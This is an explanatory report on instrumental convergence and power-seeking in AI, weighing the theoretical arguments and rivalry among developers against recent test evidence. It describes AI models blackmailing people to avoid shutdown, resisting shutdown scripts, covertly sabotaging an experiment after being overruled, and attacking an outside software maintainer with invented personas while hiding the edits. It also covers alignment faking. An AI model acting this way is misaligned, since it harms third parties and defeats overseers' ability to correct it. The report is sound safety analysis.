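# Instrumental Drives and Competition in the Deployment of Advanced AI

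## What are instrumental drives, and what rivalry surrounds AI?

Instrumental drives are tendencies to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as survival, resources and influence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have such drives whatever their makers had built them to do. Such systems were hypothetical at the time. Companies and states now compete to build highly capable AI, which raises the further question of whether this rivalry pushes AI systems themselves to compete for resources and power, or whether people can set the systems' goals independently of it.

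### Agents, goals and power

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps to reach a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, adds that an agent uses tools and works with little or no human oversight. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is not much of an agent by itself. The philosopher Christian Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that it becomes one when developers build it into a larger program. A user states an objective, the model drafts a plan, and the program carries it out and revises it as results come in.

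An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps reach another goal. For example, most students who want to become doctors have to pass chemistry, but few of them care about chemistry for its own sake.

Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, computing capacity, passwords, information and the trust of people who sign contracts are all power in this sense. Tarsney points out that most of the instrumental goals writers attribute to AI are ways of gaining or keeping power. Survival is one of them, since an agent that no longer runs can't bring about any outcomes.

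Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) shows how these intentions can differ with the case of a system that follows its developer's intentions by refusing a user's instruction that contradicts its training. The paper also distinguishes alignment from control. People might keep a misaligned system under control if the safety measures around it are strong enough, though researchers dispute whether any measures would be strong enough for a highly capable system. Alignment does not make a system peaceful, because an agent aligned with a user who intends to ruin a competitor will help the user do so.

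### The drives Omohundro named

Omohundro's paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. According to its argument, an advanced AI system will tend to:

- model its own workings and improve itself
- make its goals explicit, as a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is)
- act like the rational agent of economics, which picks the action with the highest expected utility
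- protect its utility function from changes, and protect whatever measures its success from corruption
- protect itself from harm
- acquire resources and use them efficiently

The standard illustration is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro used it in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. A later blog post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that the robot has a reason to break into computers, because more computing power would improve its play, and to rob banks, because money would pay for chess books and tutors. It would also resist a programmer who wanted it to care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

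For the robot to behave this way, its goal must give no weight to the harm it does, and it must be clever enough to see the connection between, say, a bank and a chess tutor. It doesn't need to hate anyone or fear death. Omohundro calls the drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so on this account a designer can prevent the behaviour by building in the right countermeasures.

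In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) accepted the idea of instrumental drives but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, like hunger. Many people share the instrumental goal of filing a tax return, for example, but nobody has an urge to do it. Bostrom instead framed the matter as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals, because the same few things raise the chances of success for most goals in most situations.

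Together, the theses imply that high intelligence alone would not make a machine want good things, and that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might still use harmful means. Both theses have critics. Some researchers have proved theorems about when agents seek power, and philosophers disagree about how much the theorems establish.

### How Omohundro brought in rivalry

In 2008, Omohundro already gave competition from other agents as a reason why AI systems would become rational in the economist's sense. In his example, an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting its resources, and anyone who notices can make money from it. Competitors therefore punish inconsistency in both markets and biological evolution. He argued that a self-improving AI would go further and repair weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

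Bostrom was less sure about that last step. An agent that does not expect to meet clever exploiters loses little by being somewhat inconsistent, and it saves the effort of becoming more consistent. If so, the pressure towards strict rationality depends a good deal on which other agents it deals with, and would be stronger in a market full of skilled opponents than in back-office work.

Rivalry became more prominent in a second paper, published in 2014. Its preprint, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013), opens with the claim that "Military and economic pressures are driving the rapid development of autonomous systems." Omohundro warns that such systems are likely to behave harmfully unless people design them with great care. As a remedy, he proposed in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) building a series of limited systems with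 mathematical proofs of their safety, and using each to help build a more powerful successor.

The argument is that keeping a person in the loop slows a system down to human pace, and in some contests whoever does so loses to someone who does not. *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), another of the posts that Omohundro drew from the preprint, mentions high-frequency trading, last-second bidding in online auctions, missile defence and cyber warfare. It also cites a 2010 report in which the United States Air Force predicted that by 2030 humans would be the weakest link in a wide array of systems.

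Omohundro uses Israel's Iron Dome missile defence to show what designers build under this pressure. "Stop incoming missiles" is an inadequate goal for the system, because each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, while the rocket it destroys may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. The controller has to weigh expected harm against expected cost for many rockets at once, and because lives are at stake, designers will want it to do so consistently. That amounts to maximising expected utility, and the drives then follow as they did for the chess robot.

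The argument is weak where it generalizes from the Iron Dome missile controller to AI in general. The designer of a missile controller can write down what it should weigh. Present-day general-purpose models learn from data instead of running on hand-written instructions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, so the idea of a designer choosing a utility function fits them only loosely. They may still end up behaving as if they had one, but the Iron Dome example does not establish that.

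In this argument, rivalry acts mostly on people, and explains why they would build fast, autonomous, goal-directed machines. The drives come from the machine's own reasoning, and a machine with no competitors would have them too. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without rivals would still have reasons to gather resources far beyond its immediate needs. He is more guarded about one that faces rivals of similar strength. A latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach, and strategy among such agents complicates the picture "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". The founding texts therefore give reasons to expect AI systems to seek power, and to expect rivals to build such systems in a hurry, but they do not settle whether having rivals makes an AI system seek more power than it otherwise would.

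### Three rivalries

"Competition" in this debate covers contests between quite different parties.

AI developers compete for customers, investors and technical leadership. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), the signatories said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In this report, competitive pressure means the loss an actor suffers if it holds back while its rivals do not.

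States also compete, above all the United States and China. According to Axios, American laboratories and policymakers fear that the United States would cede the lead to China if it slowed down alone. States also want AI for their armed forces, where falling behind can have worse consequences than lost market share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors come from 13 countries, acknowledges that companies and nations often compete on AI capabilities, but says that research on managing the risks is often in their mutual interest.

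AI agents working for different owners also compete with one another in markets, auctions and negotiations. Trading programs have done this for many years, but general-purpose agents are newer to it. The *Singapore Consensus* reports a sharp increase in their deployment in 2025 and lists managing many interacting agents among the areas where practice is still immature.

An AI system is itself a competitor only in this last kind of contest. The contests can also occur separately. For example, two laboratories may compete for the same customers even if their products never interact, and two agents made by the same laboratory may bargain with each other over a shipment.

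### Four routes from rivalry to a contest for power

Suppose an electric bicycle company uses an AI agent to buy battery cells. The agent's task is to keep the factory supplied at the lowest cost. Cells are scarce, and other bicycle makers have their own purchasing agents. This agent could come to compete for power in at least four ways.

The agent could reason that it would buy more cheaply if it had a higher spending limit, could see other companies' bids, and had some assurance that nobody would replace it halfway through a contract. It would then try to get these things, although nobody asked it to. Omohundro and Bostrom describe this kind of reasoning. A purchasing agent with no competitors could reason the same way, but competitors add a reason to hurry, because if the agent leaves cells on the market, someone else may buy them.

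The bicycle company could order its agent to buy up the supply of cells so that the other factories stand idle, and the agent could comply, as a human buyer might. The agent would be well aligned with its user, and the ambition would be entirely the company's. Better alignment with users would therefore not prevent this, but competition law might, or a developer that trains its agents to refuse such orders.

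Selection, in which some variants of AI are copied and kept while others are dropped, could favour grasping agents. Suppose the firm that sells purchasing agents offers fifty versions that behave slightly differently. Customers keep the versions that secure the most cells for the least money and cancel the others, and the seller makes more copies of the ones they keep. If versions that hoard, bluff or tie suppliers into exclusive contracts get better results, most of the agents in use will do these things after a few rounds. This can happen without any agent reasoning about power or any customer asking for such behaviour.

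*Autonomous systems are imminent* contains an early version of this idea. An agent that runs a business at a profit is cheaper to replicate than a system that needs a lot of human intervention, so copying for profit would favour agents that work without supervision. People disagree about how closely this resembles natural selection.

Or the developer could drop its safeguards. It plans two months of testing and a rule that a person must approve every contract above a certain sum, but after a rival releases a similar product, it cuts the testing to a week and makes the rule optional. The agent's goals haven't changed, but if training has left it with some tendency to overreach, the developer is now less likely to discover that tendency, and the bicycle company is less likely to stop the agent when it overreaches. The rivalry that matters here is between developers, and the bicycle makers need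 not be competing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management.

The four routes can combine. An agent that reasons its way towards a higher spending limit is more dangerous if its developer has skipped the tests that would have revealed this. But any one route could be open while the other three are closed, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. If the purchasing agent raises its own spending limit unasked, that is evidence about whether AI systems reason their way to power, but not about whether customers would keep such an agent or cancel it after the first audit. An agent that corners the market under orders has shown obedience, but its behaviour without the order remains unknown. The petition of the 1,200 employees is good evidence about the pressure on laboratories, but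 it does not show what their models would do with a budget and a list of suppliers.

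## Does almost any goal give an AI reason to seek power?

The instrumental convergence thesis extends Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot and its off switch to nearly every final goal. It is easiest to examine with one agent and no rivals, because any reason the agent has to seek power must then come from its own goal and circumstances.

Most of the mathematical work is about whether an agent would accept shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that a power-seeking agent will avoid shutdown under nearly every definition of power. But an agent that resists shutdown does not necessarily seek power, because it might want nothing else from anyone.

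### Counting goals

The first formal theory came from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a fixed list of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the action and current state determine the next state, or the odds of several next states. A reward function gives each state a number and represents the agent's goal. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At 0.5, each step of delay halves how much a reward counts, and close to 1 a delay hardly matters. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

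Suppose a warehouse robot can either switch off for good or stay on and settle permanently into sorting parcels, sweeping the floor or counting stock. These four outcomes have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the robot is so patient that only the outcome it ends up in matters. It will stay on unless switching off has the reward of 4.

The four numbers can be assigned in 24 ways. The 4 goes to "off" in six of them, since the other three numbers can be arranged in six ways. In the other 18, or three quarters of the total, the 4 goes to an activity and the robot stays on, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. A goal picked at random is more likely to require being on because three of the four options do.

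Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by this kind of count. They shuffle a reward function's numbers across the states in every possible way. "Most" means that, whichever reward function they start from, at least as many shuffles favour the first option as favour the second. The proof assumes that the environment has a symmetry in which the futures left open by the first option include a relabelled copy of those left open by the second. In the warehouse, swapping the labels "off" and "sorting" turns the future "off for ever" into "sorting for ever", which a robot that stays on can reach. The reverse is impossible because no relabelling can fit the three futures open to a robot that stays on into the one future open to a robot that is switched off.

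*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later established a minimum for this ratio. If swapping rewards can turn each goal that favours switching off into n separate goals that favour staying on, then at least n goals favour staying on for every one that favours switching off. The robot's reward of 4 can move from "off" to any of three activities, so n is 3, which matches the 18 goals that favour staying on and the 6 that favour switching off.

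Turner and colleagues also give power a formula. For a state s and a discount rate γ,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of the agent's current state, V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects from that state onwards, and E is an average over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns a total that could grow without limit into an average per step. If the robot's four rewards are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average of one such number, and the power of being on is 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

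Most goals can favour the option with less power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with power 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal for two thirds of random goals, because for those goals the more powerful state is a detour.

Impatience can also reverse the result. Suppose the robot's discount rate is 0.5, and staying on means one step without reward while it picks an activity. Staying on is then better only if some activity's reward is more than twice the reward for being off. Of the 24 orders, switching off is better in 12, the options tie in six, and staying on is better only in the six where being off has a reward of 1. Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown therefore concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future.

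They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

### When training sets the rewards

The robot stays on in three quarters of the orders. Its chance of staying on would be 75% if every order were equally likely, but developers don't assign rewards at random. If training puts the highest reward on "off" 95 times in 100, the robot stays on 5 times in 100. The theorem is still true of the 24 orders, but it is no longer much help in predicting what this robot will do.

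Training can make the difference even larger. Suppose the developer trains the robot to switch off when asked, and it reliably does so. This behaviour rules out the 18 of the 24 orders that would have made it stay on, leaving only the six that favour switching off.

The shuffling argument applies again if the robot meets a situation unlike anything in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered all the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training, and assumed that it ends up with one of them at random. They then put the agent in a new state from which it can't reach any of the states it trained on. Training doesn't determine the rewards there, so Krakovna and Kramar can shuffle them. If there are n new states that the agent can return to again and again, and the discount rate is high enough, the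 agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. With three such states, this bound is again 3/4.

This proof depends on the assumption that the new off switch is an unknown outcome, whose reward has no connection with the off switch in training. A robot that had learned a general rule, such as "switch off when a person asks", would apply it to the new switch too. But agents sometimes learn the wrong rule. Krakovna and Kramar cite an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

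An AI may also behave well in training for the wrong reason. A robot that values sorting at 4 and being off at 1 might still switch off on request if it expects the developer to retrain it for refusing. Switching off in training would then no longer rule out the 18 orders. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this argument about future AI with misaligned, wide-ranging goals. Such a system would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, so training would reward that behaviour and reinforce the goals behind it. The system would seek power more openly once it noticed that training was over. This would explain how a developer could try to make the rewards asymmetric and fail, but it assumes the system already has such goals and can tell training from deployment.

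Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument also applies to agents that aren't optimal, if changing the settings of their decision procedure, such as its reward function, can redirect their choices. They call such a procedure retargetable. A program that always presses the same button is not retargetable, and neither is a learning algorithm too weak to find the alternatives. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the older algorithm DQN doesn't learn to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they considered, whereas Go-Explore, which explores far better, probably could. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect stronger training methods to produce power-seeking for most settings of the reward. Retargetability also lets a developer choose a setting that doesn't produce power-seeking, though Turner and colleagues warn that a harmless one may be hard to specify.

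There is also a gap between the mathematics and present-day systems. Turner has argued that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming what the trained network pursues. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies this caution to all the theorems. Researchers have proved or measured power-seeking in optimal agents with symmetric rewards, in agents whose goals fit their training, and in small simulated grids. It is still an open empirical question whether the most advanced AI systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

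### From useful to pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that often travel together under the name of instrumental convergence. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets them out, with power as the example:

- **Goal Realization:** power would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
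- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition of the thesis treats Goal Pursuit as a consequence of Goal Realization. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, thinks this is a bad inference. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and might well fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

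One response is that getting power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks minor is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This objection is only partly right, because becoming more capable can reduce the time an attempt takes and its risk of failure, whatever the agent wants.

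Gallow then supposes that an AI's desires are drawn at random and asks which choices become more likely than chance. Such an AI leans towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. Only the preservation of desires is on Bostrom's list. The tendency towards more choices resembles the warehouse robot's reason for staying on, but it isn't a tendency towards survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can play Russian roulette or leave the game alive, and if it plays and survives, it gets to choose again. Random desires tend to favour playing because it can lead to more choices.

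These tendencies may also be too weak to predict much. A person who picks a number between one and one billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either.

Gallow proved that, of any two complete plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. A commenter on Gallow's draft pointed out that nearly all the best plans could still begin with the same step, such as an early investment in technology that makes every later action more effective. Instrumental convergence is about such first steps. Gallow replied that there would also be a bias against these plans if their results were less predictable, and admitted to having no idea which bias would be stronger.

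Tarsney gives the thesis more support, defining an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The agent maximises expected utility, and its goals come from a random process that treats all outcomes alike. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If an option widens the range in every direction, as money that helps with any purpose might, the agent is practically certain to choose that option and will accept at least some small risk to get it. Survival and free information fit this pattern fairly well, because an agent that stays on can still do nothing, and it can ignore information it doesn't need.

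Most real choices close some options while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict these choices without more information about the agent's goals. In the proof's four-outcome case, the agent has two options. One lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

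| Agent's goals | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the worst outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the best. No single way of ranking these two options by power would predict both choices. Tarsney therefore concludes that the thesis has some truth but is of limited use in forecasting.

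### To a catastrophic degree

Thorstad acknowledges having many goals that money would help achieve, but would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone arguing for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit must therefore show that an AI's other goals would not restrain it.

The usual informal argument is that developers will deploy misaligned AI, and that misaligned AI will want enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that values people's tea-drinking slightly too much is misaligned but not dangerous. To be dangerous in this way, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss.

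Thorstad finds no example of failed training that comes close to this. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. These were simple systems, and Thorstad expects language models to avoid such mistakes because they understand what people mean. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave moral reasons.

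That exchange is weak evidence about what an AI would pursue. GPT-4o evidently identified what was wrong with the plan, but a model can state a moral reason in conversation without acting on it during a long task with real tools. Records of what AI agents did when they had the opportunity are better evidence.

Thorstad's case against the theorems is stronger. The theorems concern shutdown, so they suggest why people might be unable to stop an AI that is already trying to disempower them, but they don't explain why it would start trying. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is also just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that position in order to save whales, for example.

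Thorstad next objects that the counting argument can also favor harmless behavior. Suppose the robot's off state is replaced with Dreamland, a place it can enter but never leave. Dreamland has, say, nine states, and in each the robot harmlessly counts a different sheep. There are now 12 outcomes, and in nine cases out of 12 the highest reward is for counting a sheep. By the same reasoning that led to the conclusion that the robot would refuse to switch off, it would now go to Dreamland.

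Perhaps developers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland, or perhaps a sophisticated agent would regard nine ways of counting sheep as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer. But accepting it means no longer inferring what an agent will do from the number of states available, and the conclusion about shutdown depended on that inference.

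An agent with safe goals isn't necessarily just lucky, even if most shuffles of its goals would be unsafe. Thorstad gives the analogy of a person who helps an old lady across the street. Swapping the values this person places on helping her and robbing her would make the person a robber. If blackmail and murder are also options, most shuffles of the person's values favour crime. The person still isn't lucky to be decent, because people don't acquire their values by shuffling.

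These objections succeed against any attempt to derive catastrophe from the theorems alone, which Turner and colleagues did not claim to do. Thorstad's comparison with the old lady is weaker when applied to AI. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent, even with imperfect moral learning and training data, to conclude reliably that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. But the agent could reach that conclusion and not act on it. The orthogonality thesis allows for an agent that understands morality and is indifferent to it, and the dispute is about whether training would produce one. Thorstad has shown that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs further assumptions about how AI systems learn, but has not shown that it is false.

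### When the attempt would be worth it

In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) admits to having left instrumental convergence too vague in earlier work and tries to supply the missing conditions. Carlsmith groups these conditions as prerequisites of agency, motivation and incentive.

The agency prerequisites require the AI to make plans, act on them consistently, and consider plans for gaining power that its developers did not intend. The motivation prerequisites require it to care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain the power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from stolen computing capacity. Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet these conditions, or something close to them, by default, because companies want AI that can run a business or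 carry out a week-long project. The incentive prerequisites, which are less certain, require that seeking power be the AI's best option overall, after weighing the alternatives, the risks and anything it dislikes about the means.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of success, and if she succeeds she must flee abroad and live under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad failure would be, and how content she is with her job.

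To illustrate how these interact, suppose she values the money at 100, failure at −80 and her ordinary life at 10, and her aversion to lying and stealing subtracts 60 from the value of success. With a 50% chance of success, theft has an expected value of 0.5 × (100 − 60) + 0.5 × (−80) = −20, so she stays honest. At 99%, it rises to 38.8 and she steals, with the same scruples as before. If her aversion subtracted 90 instead, theft would be worth 9.1 even at 99%, less than the 10 she places on her ordinary life, and she would stay honest.

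A superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many different ways would have little reason to worry about failing. Its objections to particular methods may not stop it either, since it could look for a method it doesn't object to. Carlsmith argues that even weak instrumental convergence is enough in that case, because the AI needs only to prefer having taken over, for whatever purpose, to its best alternative. This is the most direct argument for Thorstad's third claim, and it depends on an extreme imbalance of power that Carlsmith thinks people should try to avoid and may well be able to avoid.

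Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent that maximises expected utility could prefer anything to having it. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so the difficulty of ranking different kinds of power matters less for an agent with a good chance of getting almost all of it. Such an agent could still decline to seek power if its prospects were already very good or if the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. The thesis predicts relatively little in a world where even the strongest agents can't hope for anything like absolute power, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

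Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known defenders of the thesis, start with the extreme case of a superintelligence. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare its need for resources with a driver's need for fuel. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them must refuel at some point. The AI in their argument cares about a great many strange things, perhaps millions, and although it doesn't hate people, happy, free humans are not the best means to any of them. Some of these preferences are open-ended, so no amount of resources would fully satisfy them.

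An agent with a million preferences has a lasting use for more resources if even one of them is open-ended, unlike Gallow's milk delivery, which ends when the milk arrives. But a single strong enough concern for people would also keep the agent from taking what they depend on, just as Thorstad's other values rule out the bank robbery. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about humans. They don't expect this of one built with current methods, because they think these methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals that researchers can hardly predict or shape. The usefulness of power is not evidence for that claim about training.

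An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each member has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would then have reason to disempower others.

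Thorstad thinks the weakness of the arguments matters for policy. Britain convened an international summit on existential risks from AI in 2023, and California's legislature later passed a bill aimed largely at such risks. Thorstad writes that concern on that scale should rest on a correspondingly strong argument. Tarsney asks for less certainty, saying a 50/50 chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about". But Tarsney is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, because it is not yet clear that it will be hard to reliably train such tendencies out of an AI.

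## Have AI systems sought resources or power unasked?

Since 2025, researchers have had some direct evidence of what trained systems do when they have a chance to gain power. Part of it comes from staged tests, in which experimenters write a scenario and watch how a model acts. Most of the rest comes from two incidents in July 2026, when AI agents attacked real people and companies that had nothing to do with their tasks. A system that acts this way may want power, or it may only be trying to finish its task. It may also be playing a part that the scenario suggests, or it may have misjudged where it is and whom its actions affect.

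### Models facing replacement or shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested models from several companies in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, some models blackmailed a user to prevent their own shutdown. Models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to take actions like blackmail or corporate espionage when they had enough autonomy and faced an obstacle to their goals. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning, and knew of no comparable case in real use at the time. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages of the study.

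The blackmail scenario presented the model with an imminent threat and an easy way to avert it, so it is good evidence that a model can resort to blackmail but poor evidence of how often one would. The scenario also resembles a familiar kind of story about machines, and a language model trained on such stories may just be continuing the plot. That behavior would still be a problem in a real office. But in situations that don't resemble a story, a model that continues stories should behave differently from one that wants to survive.

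Palisade Research, another group that tests AI models, ran a simpler test in which models worked through a series of questions, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, the models learned that the next request would run a script that shut them down. The researchers, Schlatter and colleagues, counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. They concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems and be difficult to remove. By contrast, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

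Palisade's measure can't distinguish a model that resists shutdown to keep running from one that resists to finish its task, because a model that answers the remaining questions does both. A version with the shutdown after the last question would be more informative, because a model that resisted then would have no task left to finish.

Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests with its newer models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for other failures. In one simulation, a model working as a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment because it thinks the experiment will remove another model's ability to say that it withdraws consent. Its manager has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Moonshot's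 Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs in total. Several of those ten still interfered without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs.

Gemini gained no resources by this and was not saving itself. It overrode the people in charge because of an objection that the scenario had supplied. The scenario also gave it two months of fictional work history and a reputation as the team's unofficial technical lead, so role-playing is a plausible explanation. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini remarked that it might be in a test. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show that suspicion caused the sabotage. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking models by these figures, because they had adjusted the scenario to particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro,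 until it produced failures.

One reported case occurred outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into accepting it.

### An attack on a software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded a more serious case of this kind. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, the institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's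 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used.

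Accounts, false identities and a maintainer's trust count as power in the sense used in this report, and nobody had told the agent to acquire them. UK AISI judges that it wanted them in order to complete the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it also went out of bounds in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems, which suggests that they did not want power generally.

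Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated "personas", so it might have mistaken real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack reduced this to three runs in 25.

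Lack of information therefore doesn't explain the attack. A plain prohibition usually stopped the model, so it doesn't seem to have been determined to get hold of the project at any cost. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest motivated reasoning. They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that let the model carry on. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was a machine because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers think the model was probably trying to complete its task, and that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish. They call their evidence for this indirect, because they could not see how Anthropic had trained the model.

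In this part of the study, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is a good reason to discount GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours, which Thorstad offered as reassurance.

The researchers then built 100 simulated exercises of the same general kind and ran eight models through them:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
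|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

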